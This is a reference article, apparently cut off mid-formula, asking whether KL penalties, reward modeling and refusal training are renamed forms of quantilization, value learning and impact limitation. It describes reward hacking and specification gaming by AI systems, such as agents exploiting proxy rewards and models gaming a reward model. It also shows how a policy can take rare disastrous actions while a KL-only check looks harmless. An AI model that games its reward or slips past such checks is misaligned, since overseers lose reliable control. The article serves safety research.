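# Partial or renamed adoption of old alignment ideas in frontier AI training

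## Which old ideas are said to have been adopted, and what would count as adoption?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. During much of the 2010s, researchers wrote about hypothetical agents because nothing like today's general-purpose language models existed yet. They proposed ways to stop a powerful agent from pursuing its goal too hard, to have it learn what people value, and to limit the changes it makes to the world. By the early 2020s, many of these proposals looked stalled.

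Some people now argue that AI companies have adopted several of the proposals in a weaker form or under other names. Each such claim is a mapping, which holds that a technique in use is the same, or nearly the same, as an older alignment idea. The three main mappings are that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning is quantilization, that reward modeling is value learning, and that refusal policies are impact limitation. Each mapping that holds up adds an entry to the adoption record, the list of alignment proposals that have reached the most capable models and the years each took. A longer record makes it more plausible that today's theoretical proposals will be deployed too.

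### The three older ideas

Mild optimization means building systems that pursue a goal only to a limited degree. Its best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2015 while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Taylor was worried about agents that always take the action with the highest expected score, since no score covers everything people care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one weighted by how likely a human is to perform each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 10 percent. Bizarre strategies stay unlikely because the trusted distribution gives them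 little weight, and Taylor proved a limit on how much expected harm the selection can add.

Value learning addresses a different problem, that nobody knows how to write down what people value. Its proponents wanted an AI that is uncertain about human values, infers them from evidence and acts on what it infers. In the early to mid 2010s the leading technique was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on a 2019 paper in this line, describes the naive plan of the time: take a large database of human behavior, such as the internet, recover a reward function from it, and train an AI to maximize that function. Researchers knew the plan had serious problems, including that behavior alone does not settle what a person wants, because any action could reflect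 a preference, a bias or some mixture. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a robot act together to satisfy the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and let the human teach it.

Impact limitation addresses side effects. *Impact regularization*, a forum's short guide to the topic, gives the simplest illustration, in which designers reward an AI for crossing a room quickly and the best policy makes a huge mess on the way. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University, made some of the first suggestions for a remedy in the early 2010s, and Alex Turner took up the problem again in a series of posts that began in 2019. The hope was to penalize an agent for large effects in general, so that nobody would have to list the bad ones.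 *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, describes an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. Its designers would want it to avoid building paint machines that keep replicating once the cars are done. A list of forbidden effects would be long and full of value judgments, and it would miss whatever its writers had not thought of. "Have fewer side effects" might have a simpler core, but according to the same entry, no one had found a compact definition of it. Under one obvious formula, for example, an AI told to cure cancer with minimum impact might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

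### How companies train a frontier model

The frontier pipeline is the sequence of training and deployment steps behind the most capable models. It begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *RLHF Book Full Text*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a string of website metadata.

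Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-word training on examples of questions with good answers, and the model learns to answer questions. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model takes in any text and outputs a single number.

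Once developers have a reward model, they can apply reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process, from comparisons to adjusted model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard three-stage recipe for it in 2022. The score in RLHF is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it over-optimization when a model learns too much from such a score and gets worse at everything outside it. To limit this, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference policy, and subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the trained model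 drifts from that copy.

A newer stage replaces the reward model with a program, such as a test suite for code or an answer checker for mathematics. Lambert's team coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the fall of 2024, while working on the open model Tülu 3. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made this training famous, used 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Verifiable-reward training has since taken up a larger share of computing. Lambert notes in a lecture that training for reasoning models also often dropped the KL penalty so that the models could learn more.

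Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Developers do this without a separate method, by including good refusals among the fine-tuning examples and setting up rewards that favor declining where the company wants the model to decline. A company describes how its models should act in a behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. This document can guide the people who write examples and compare answers, and some companies also use its text directly in training. The order of these training steps varies, and companies repeat and interleave them.

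### What the KL penalty measures

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y to some prompt, and π₀(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives it. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words: draw answers from the trained model, note for each one the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model makes it than the reference policy does, and take the average. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise.

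Suppose the reference policy chooses between two answers with equal probability and training shifts the split to 90–10. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.37. If the reference policy instead gives one of the answers once in a thousand times and training raises that to half the time, the divergence is about 2.76. Swapping the two models in the formula reduces the second figure to only about 0.69. RLHF uses the version that heavily penalizes making a rare answer common, and if the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the penalty for using it is infinite.

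Developers put the pieces together by training the model to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to reward. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference policy, while a small one allows it to move further away in order to increase reward. Two recent technical accounts explain the penalty in engineering language. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes it as a way to stabilize training and prevent overfitting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that it keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

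### Who asserts the mappings, and who denies them

The plainest statement of the first mapping is a 2026 comment on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place. It replied to a question about which alignment ideas people had more or less abandoned, which listed impact measures, quantilizers and CIRL among the candidates. The commenter disagreed about quantilizers, arguing that a KL penalty against a pretrained model is "basically a more mathematically-elegant version of quantilization" because it takes a distribution known to be reasonably safe and optimizes it in a bounded way. Developers had usually added the penalty because a model's output became incoherent without it, the commenter said, so the field arrived at quantilization "entirely by accident." The commenter warned that companies might therefore stop using the penalty, or might already have stopped. They could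 also run many rounds of training, each with a penalty only against the model from the previous round, and so drift far from the pretrained model in small steps.

In the same comment, the commenter made a parallel claim about myopia, the old proposal to give an agent such a short time horizon that it has no reason to want lasting influence over the world. When training treats each reply as a complete episode and rewards it at the end, the model's reward doesn't depend on how the rest of the conversation goes. The commenter thought this too had happened mostly by accident, because long episodes make it hard to tell which action earned the reward. They acknowledged that their information might be out of date.

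The link to quantilization is weaker in the research literature. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls quantilization a "closely related approach" to KL regularization, which describes a similarity without claiming adoption. Another LessWrong commenter thought that focusing on the resemblance missed the point of Taylor's paper, because the valuable part was a theorem about what a quantilizer guarantees. The commenter considered the advice to stay near a safe policy, which RLHF follows anyway, much less important.

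*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a rival mapping for the same technique. It treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The model that best satisfies the penalized objective is then exactly the belief one would hold after updating on that evidence. To show what goes wrong without the penalty, the post describes a model rewarded only for including the word "Paris." It learned to repeat the word as often as possible, though a single mention earned the full reward. Some readers were not persuaded that the penalty had such a principled basis, and one called it an optimization hack. If the mathematics of one technique fits both Taylor's proposal and ordinary Bayesian statistics, the fit alone cannot show which of them, if either, the technique came from.

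A more modest position does not involve old proposals. *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, another forum post, traces reinforcement learning algorithms from 1992 to 2024 and finds a trend toward limiting how much a model's behavior changes in a single update. Its author suggests that ordinary capabilities research may be supplying a safety property "for free." One commenter doubted this, arguing that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain a model's long-term plans.

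The retrospective on CIRL describes reward modeling as a partial adoption of the assistance-game proposal. Training a reward model on human preferences and optimizing against it had become the default by 2022, its author writes, but in a "much cruder form" than the assistance-game papers had proposed, with no human acting alongside the AI and no representation of people's uncertainty about their own preferences. The author also compares the naive plan of the mid-2010s to the plan, popular around 2022, of having a language model predict what people want and training against the prediction. JD Pressman went much further in 2025, arguing that language models had basically solved the problem of getting human values into a machine before it becomes superintelligent. When challenged that users can still trick models into harmful behavior, Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably too strong,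 but defended the narrower claim that a usable description of human values now exists where none did before. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view of the reward model itself, calling it "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024), a measure of what looks good to raters that a model soon learns to game.

Refusal policies resemble impact limitation more loosely. A model that refuses and a low-impact agent both hold back from something they could have done, and in both cases the designer gives up some usefulness to avoid harm. But Arbital distinguishes limiting side effects in general from listing the bad ones, and a refusal policy looks much more like a list. Whether the resemblance is enough to count as adoption depends on how much weight one gives that distinction.

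### Five tests of adoption

These people disagree partly about facts and partly about what "adopted" means. Researchers who study how innovations spread faced the second problem long ago. Early studies treated adoption as copying, so a farmer either planted the new hybrid corn or did not. Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* was first published in 1962, later also counted cases where users changed an innovation as they adopted it, which the field calls re-invention. He concluded that innovations users can alter tend to spread faster and last longer.

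Researchers who evaluate health and school programs worry about the opposite mistake. They measure implementation fidelity, which is how closely the people delivering a program follow its designers' intentions. If a clinic keeps a program's name but drops the part that made it work, the clinic's results are weak evidence about the original program. In much of this research, they try to identify a program's core components and accept changes to the rest.

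Both concerns apply to alignment ideas. The five tests below are this reference's own, and they separate questions that the word "adopted" runs together.

1. Mechanism: does the deployed technique work in the same way as the old idea?
2. Guarantee: does the protection that the idea promised hold under the conditions in which companies use the technique?
3. Descent: does a traceable line run from the idea to the technique?
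4. Retention: do companies keep the technique for safety even when it costs performance?
5. Counterfactual: would the frontier pipeline have been different had nobody published the idea?

The mechanism test compares two procedures step by step and ignores their history. Its weakness is that different procedures can match if they are described too generally. For example, "start from something trusted and improve on it a little" fits quantilizers and KL penalties, but it also fits most apprenticeships. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify which steps are essential before comparing the procedures, much as fidelity researchers identify core components.

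A procedure can keep its mechanism and lose its guarantee, because a proof holds only where its assumptions do. MIRI noted in its announcement that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of trusted distribution. The same selection rule gives no protection when it is run on a distribution that nobody has reason to trust. For ideas that never came with a proof, the test has to be empirical, based on whether the failure that worried their proposers becomes rarer.

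Evidence that a technique came from an alignment idea includes citations, researchers who brought the idea from an alignment group to a company, and developers' own accounts of why they added the technique. A citation in a related-work section is weak evidence, because it may record a resemblance that somebody noticed afterward. Dates can rule out adoption if the technique is older than the idea, but they cannot establish it, because a later technique may have other sources.

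Retention is about motive, which is hard to judge while the same technique helps both safety and performance. If a company keeps a penalty because its models write gibberish without it, we learn nothing about the company's concern for safety. We learn more from whether the company keeps the penalty once it starts to slow learning or lower scores. Rogers's finding about durability may not hold here, because engineers who re-invent a safety idea to improve performance may also drop it for that reason.

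The counterfactual test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can rerun the history of machine learning without a particular paper. The best substitutes are cases in which people built the same thing without having encountered the idea. An idea can also have influence without leaving behind a technique. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that impact measures might be useful even if nobody ever runs one, because precise definitions help researchers think about related problems. An idea that helped in this way would affect the pipeline but still fail the test of mechanism.

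The tests can disagree in other ways too. Two groups can invent the same method independently, so the mechanism matches but there is no descent. A company can take an idea straight from an alignment paper and simplify it until the protection is gone. It can also take an idea from such a paper when three other teams were about to publish it, in which case the descent is real but the paper made almost no difference to the training pipeline. Fidelity research would stress the first two tests and diffusion research the third, while someone deciding whether to fund more alignment theory should care most about the fifth. The LessWrong comment on quantilizers asserts a match in mechanism but, with the words "by accident," concedes that there was no descent. If both claims are right, the quantilizer was a sound alignment idea whose publication changed nothing in how companies train their models.

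## Is a KL penalty the same thing as quantilization?

Quantilizers and KL penalties both raise the proxy reward while staying close to a trusted distribution. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, whereas a KL penalty penalizes the average change across all actions. Whether that difference matters depends on how likely the new distribution makes rare, very harmful actions, which can be worked out with fairly simple math.

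### What a quantilizer guarantees

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution D. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and sets a cutoff score so that the actions above it have a combined probability of q under D. It takes each action above the cutoff with probability D(a)/q and never takes those below it. An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. With q = 0.1, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was under D, and the relative odds within that tenth stay the same. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates D. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under D.

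The guarantee follows in two steps. By construction, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the proxy reward leaves out, measured as zero or a positive number. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

So expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times expected harm under the trusted distribution. MIRI puts the limit at 10 times the harm for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The inequality holds for every harm function c, so nobody has to know what c is. But the limit is only relative, so if the trusted distribution already does a lot of expected harm, ten times that amount may be unacceptable.

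Taylor also proved that quantilizing earns the most proxy reward of any strategy that meets the 1/q limit for every possible harm function. To meet that limit, no action a can have a probability above D(a)/q, because otherwise a harm function that puts all the harm on that action would break the limit. The way to earn the most proxy reward is then to start with the best action and give each action in turn its maximum probability until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

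This result assumes that the left-out part of the reward can only be harm, and that the agent chooses once or chooses a whole plan at once. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a designer who knew something about which actions are harmful could do better than a quantilizer by avoiding them.

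### Carey's tests of the guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined what happens when the first of those assumptions fails. Carey splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the agent receives, and an implicit reward, which the designer forgot or could not write down. Human demonstrations supply the trusted distribution, and their average implicit reward must be at least some number −k. The rationale is that a teacher who forgets to mention a mistake should still not keep making it while demonstrating.

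If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed a ceiling c, a quantilizer's expected implicit reward is at least

−k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

When c = 0, this is Taylor's limit. If k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is then at most 10. If actions can also carry hidden benefits of up to 5, that limit rises to 55. The demonstrations may now include some very harmful actions whose harm is offset, on average, by unnoticed benefits from other actions, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. As c grows, the limit rises without bound.

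When hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either plain optimization or plain imitation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer gives a worse one. When neither has a limit, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. This theorem covers every strategy that departs from the demonstrations, so it also applies to a model trained with a KL penalty. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post with the same analysis, argues that the unlimited case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have complex effects far into the future. The post leaves open whether any realistic and important task fits Taylor's assumption.

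Carey also ran experiments in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit.

- In Mountain Car-RR, a car sits between two hills and loses a point for every time step it takes to reach the finish. The proxy reward is how far right the car is. Carey had 901 human demonstrations.
- In Hopper-RR, a simulated robot has to stay upright and move forward. The proxy is how far it leans forward on average. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
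- Video Pinball-RR uses the game's score as the proxy. A player can run up that score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table forever, and the true reward subtracts points for time spent doing this. There were 380 demonstrations, from an existing collection of human play.

Carey trained a reinforcement learning agent on each proxy reward, an imitator on all the demonstrations, and several quantilizers on the top-scoring fraction q of them, with q as low as 0.01. In all three environments the reinforcement learning agent got a high proxy reward and a low true one. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time, including in the two environments where the theory gives no guarantee.

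The quantilizers did much less well against imitation. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat the imitator in Hopper, but quantilizers with a larger q hardly improved on the imitator, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is true for the optimizers but not for the imitators. Video Pinball was the only environment in which the implicit reward had a ceiling, so the method had no guarantee where it did best. Carey points to two gaps between theory and practice that may explain this: the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations rather than the full distribution, and a trained network only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

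In the related-work section, Carey identifies a planning method for robots, published in 2017 by Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch, as an independent rediscovery of quantilization. This matters for the counterfactual test because it means at least one team arrived at the procedure without Taylor's paper.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Carey's paper seems to contain a direct objection to the KL mapping. Other methods that combine imitation and optimization add the two into a weighted score, and an agent that picks the single action with the highest score can suffer unlimited hidden loss. When there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny probability under the demonstrations, so choosing one with certainty multiplies its probability enormously. *When to use quantilization* extends the objection to agents that mix the reward with the logarithm of an action's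 probability under the demonstrations.

A KL penalty looks like such a mixture, but it has an extra term. Writing out the divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log π(y) − Σ π(y) · log π₀(y)

Carey's objection applies only to the second sum, which favors answers that the reference policy would give but on its own would still lead to a single best answer. The first sum penalizes concentrating on one answer, so the best policy under the full penalty spreads probability across multiple answers.

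That policy has a closed form. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the training objective and rearranging gives

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The unique best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

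*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the Bayesian reading of the penalty exact. In this reading, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and π* is the posterior, or updated belief. Training by reinforcement learning then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique for finding the closest available approximation to a posterior too complicated to compute. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward is a perfect description of what people want. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that the method works because of the divergence, since reinforcement learning without it produces degenerate text, while other methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning get comparable results.

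The same framework covers quantilizers. Korbak and colleagues consider yes-or-no preferences, such as a rule that a chatbot must never curse. The posterior then excludes every answer that breaks the rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the rule is that the answer must score in the top tenth, the posterior is exactly a 0.1-quantilizer. So quantilizers and KL-regularized policies both result from updating a trusted prior, and both preserve the relative odds of answers with equal reward. They differ in the evidence used for the update, which is all-or-nothing for the quantilizer and graded for the KL penalty.

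This resemblance is real and partly supports the mapping, but it does not guarantee safety. A high enough reward can make a very improbable action nearly certain under a KL-regularized policy, just as strong enough evidence can, and should, make a very improbable hypothesis nearly certain in Bayesian statistics.

### Equal drift with different odds

A quantilizer and a KL limit differ even when they allow the same KL divergence from the trusted distribution. Any action a 0.1-quantilizer takes is ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, so it is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

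Suppose that the reference policy takes some disastrous act once in a million times. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 times. Now consider any policy that stays within 2.3 nats of the reference. If it takes the act with probability p and otherwise behaves as the reference policy does, its divergence is

p · ln(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / 0.999999)

At p = 0.2, the first part is 2.44 and the second is −0.18, for a total of about 2.26, which is within the limit. The highest permitted value of p is just over 20 percent. A policy can therefore stay at least as close to the reference policy as the quantilizer does, on average, and still take the disastrous act 200,000 times as often as the reference policy, compared with 10 times as often for the quantilizer.

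Making the act rarer under the reference policy helps surprisingly little. If the reference policy takes it once in a billion times, a limit of 2.3 nats still lets the trained policy take it about 13 percent of the time, whereas the quantilizer would keep it to at most one in 100 million. The divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, weighted by how often the trained policy takes the act. Making the act a thousand times more likely therefore contributes only 6.9 nats multiplied by its new probability. A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.000014 nats to hold the one-in-a-million act to one in 100,000, which would leave almost no room for training.

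Cohen and colleagues describe the KL penalty more favorably, writing that it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This is true only when the KL limit is small compared with the logarithm of one over the outcome's probability under that policy. Their preference for KL over other measures is better founded. Total variation distance measures the share of probability that a policy moves, so a limit of 20 percent would let a model move that much probability to an act the base policy would never take, which no KL limit would allow.

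Training could produce the 20 percent policy, because it is the optimum of the usual objective when the disastrous act earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is about 0.08. This requires only that the reward be badly wrong about one act, which is the kind of error quantilizers were meant to survive. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models find such errors within a KL limit.

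### When the penalty does cap the odds

The case for the mapping improves considerably if the reward has a limited range. Dividing the formula for π* by π₀ gives the factor by which the penalized optimum changes an answer's odds:

π*(y) / π₀(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit, and the two-step proof about expected harm still holds with exp(1/β) in place of 1/q.

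The size of the limit depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1 it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the worst case, where every other answer earns no reward, the one-in-a-million act would occur about 2 percent of the time. That policy's KL divergence is only 0.19 nats, less than a tenth of the quantilizer's, so a developer who monitored only KL divergence would see little to worry about.

The worst case assumes that the reference policy earns almost no reward, which is unrealistic for a competent model. Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, so it is large when those answers score well. An answer's probability is multiplied by at most exp((r − m)/β), where m is the reference policy's average reward. If m is 0.5 and β is 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 148 times as likely. If m is 0.8, the limit falls to about 7.4, which is tighter than a 0.1-quantilizer's.

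A developer could also choose β to guarantee that no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, a β of about 0.43 is enough, whatever the reference policy earns. Under those conditions, the LessWrong commenter who called the KL penalty a more elegant version of quantilization has a good argument. The penalized policy has Taylor's protection and also takes into account how good each answer is, while a quantilizer treats everything in the top tenth alike.

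Developers have to meet those conditions deliberately. A standard reward model can output any number, so they have to clip or rescale its scores to a bounded range, and they have to choose β with the ratio in mind as well as the quality of the text. The limit also applies to π*, which a trained network only approximates. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and reaching it as separate problems, each with its own ways to fail. Carey's quantilizers had the same approximation problem, so it counts against both methods.

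### Best-of-n sampling as the closer match

Best-of-n sampling is simpler than either. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that a given answer is among the n draws is at most n times its probability under the reference policy, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. Expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the reference policy, which is the same guarantee a quantilizer gives with q = 1/n. This holds for any reward, bounded or unbounded, and there is no β to set.

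Best-of-n and quantilization still produce distributions with different shapes. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer as Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. A 0.1-quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of answers, while best-of-10 does so about 65 percent of the time and sometimes returns a mediocre answer when all ten draws are mediocre. Best-of-10 therefore earns less proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same cap, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

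Beirami and colleagues also analyze rewind-and-repeat, which is effectively a quantilizer under another name. A model keeps drawing answers until one reaches a fixed score. The resulting distribution is the reference policy restricted to answers that reach that score and rescaled, so q is the chance that a single draw passes. But q varies with the prompt. On a hard prompt where one draw in a million passes, q is one in a million and the quantilizer's guarantee is very weak.

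For years researchers computed the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is improbable and n is not too large. The same paper proves that the win rate, which is how often the selected answer outscores a fresh draw from the reference policy, with ties counting as half, is at most n/(n + 1). This is because best-of-n has n of the n + 1 chances to draw the highest-scoring answer.

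The table compares the methods, using the upper limits for best-of-n and assuming that no two answers tie.

| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Largest increase in odds | One-in-a-million act becomes at most | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 26 times | 1 in 38,000 | 96% |
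| KL-penalized optimum, rewards from 0 to 1, β = 0.1 | varies | 22,000 times | about 2% | varies |
| Any policy within 2.3 nats | up to 2.30 | about 200,000 times for this act | about 20% | varies |

The quantilizer wins more often than best-of-10, which has the same cap on odds, but slightly less often than best-of-26, which has the same KL divergence. The better method therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about limiting the average drift or the odds of the worst act.

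Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, proved that best-of-n achieves essentially the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence, or average drift. They also showed that RLHF would produce essentially the same result if developers first replaced the reward with the logarithm, up to scale, of the fraction of reference answers that a given answer beats. This replacement keeps the ranking of answers the same. With the new reward, the KL-penalized optimum has the same cap as best-of-n on how much more likely any answer can become.

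The transformation matters because best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of answers. If a reward model wrongly gives a disastrous act an enormous score, the act moves to the top of the ranking, and raising its score further has no effect. In ordinary RLHF, the size of the score also matters, so each extra point multiplies the act's odds again.

Other work finds that the two methods converge under certain conditions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved this for very long answers, assuming for simplicity that a model picks each token (a word or word fragment) independently and that the reward adds up token by token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to models in which each token depends on recent context. They also found that for the two methods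 to match exactly on a single choice, the rewards must have a maximum and become exponentially rarer with distance below it.

These results support the mapping less than they might seem to. In the theorem for models with memory, the divergence between the two policies goes to zero per token, but this is again an average and doesn't limit the probability of a rare answer. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, which the reference policy gives with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. In this example, best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum have almost the same trade-off between win rate and drift, but the policies themselves can be very different, so the similar trade-off doesn't show that they are equally safe.

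Of the techniques in use, best-of-n works more like a quantilizer than the KL penalty does. Companies have used it to train models as well as to choose answers. Beirami and colleagues note, for example, that Meta's Llama 2 learned from best-of-n outputs. Moving further from the reference policy takes more draws, which limits how far best-of-n can go in practice. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move a model that far without so many draws on each prompt, so the weight of the KL penalty has to limit how far the model moves.

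### Repeated rounds and many steps

All of these guarantees cover a single selection, and they weaken quickly over a series of selections. An agent might make six decisions in a row and quantilize each one separately with q = 0.1. A sequence of six actions that each have a one-in-ten chance under the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance overall. But if each action is exactly the top tenth at its step, the quantilizer carries out the whole sequence with certainty. The cap on how much quantilizing can multiply a probability therefore rises from 10 for one step to 10⁶ for six. MIRI warns about repeated games for this reason.

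An agent can avoid the problem by quantilizing over complete plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. For this reason, Carey's theory treats whole policies as the actions. Quantilizing over plans is much harder in practice, because it requires sampling and ranking entire plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives another solution for certain multi-step decision problems. It assumes that the unknown harm enters as a penalty term in the reward, which generalizes the idea that harms in separate rounds are independent. The assumption rules out harm that comes only from a particular combination of steps, such as a sequence of individually harmless messages that together spell out a computer virus.

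Best-of-n has the same weakness when developers apply it to pieces of an answer. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best of several candidates for each block of text generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and drift as choosing among whole answers, with a tenth as many candidates. But the caps for each block multiply, so picking the best of 4 candidates in each of 10 blocks can make a particular answer up to about a million times as likely.

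With a KL penalty, the divergences add up, so the underlying probability ratios multiply. Cohen and colleagues point out that the divergence over an agent's lifetime equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Even a drift of 0.1 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 500 tokens. In the setting that Yang and colleagues analyze, best-of-n would need about e⁵⁰ draws, or 5 × 10²¹, to move as far. A limit on the whole answer prevents this growth within one answer, but an agent that writes hundreds of replies during a task can use up the allowance in each of them.

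Training k times with a KL penalty produces the same policy as training once with β divided by k, provided that each round reaches the optimum, uses the same reward and β, and takes the previous round's result as its reference policy. Each round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so the policy after two rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(2r/β). Quantilizers and best-of-n behave in the same way. Two rounds of 0.1-quantilizing with the same ranking select the top 1 percent, and applying best-of-10 to a model that already produces best-of-10 answers gives best-of-100.

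The LessWrong commenter is therefore right to worry about drifting far from the pretrained model in small steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a single round can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely, a stricter cap than that of any quantilizer in the table. Ten such rounds, each penalized against the previous round's policy, raise the cap to 22,000, the same as one round at β = 0.1. If developers instead measure the penalty against the original reference policy in every round, the optimum doesn't change after the first round.

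## Does the KL penalty give the protection quantilizers promised?

A quantilizer limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the harm is. A KL penalty gives a similar limit only if rewards are bounded and the penalty is strong. Otherwise its protection depends on what mistakes the reward model makes, how well the reference policy imitates people worth trusting, and how far training moves the model.

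### True reward as the model drifts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by the larger one. Then they optimized language models against the smaller models' scores and measured how the true reward changed.

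The proxy reward kept climbing, while the true reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the true reward well:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

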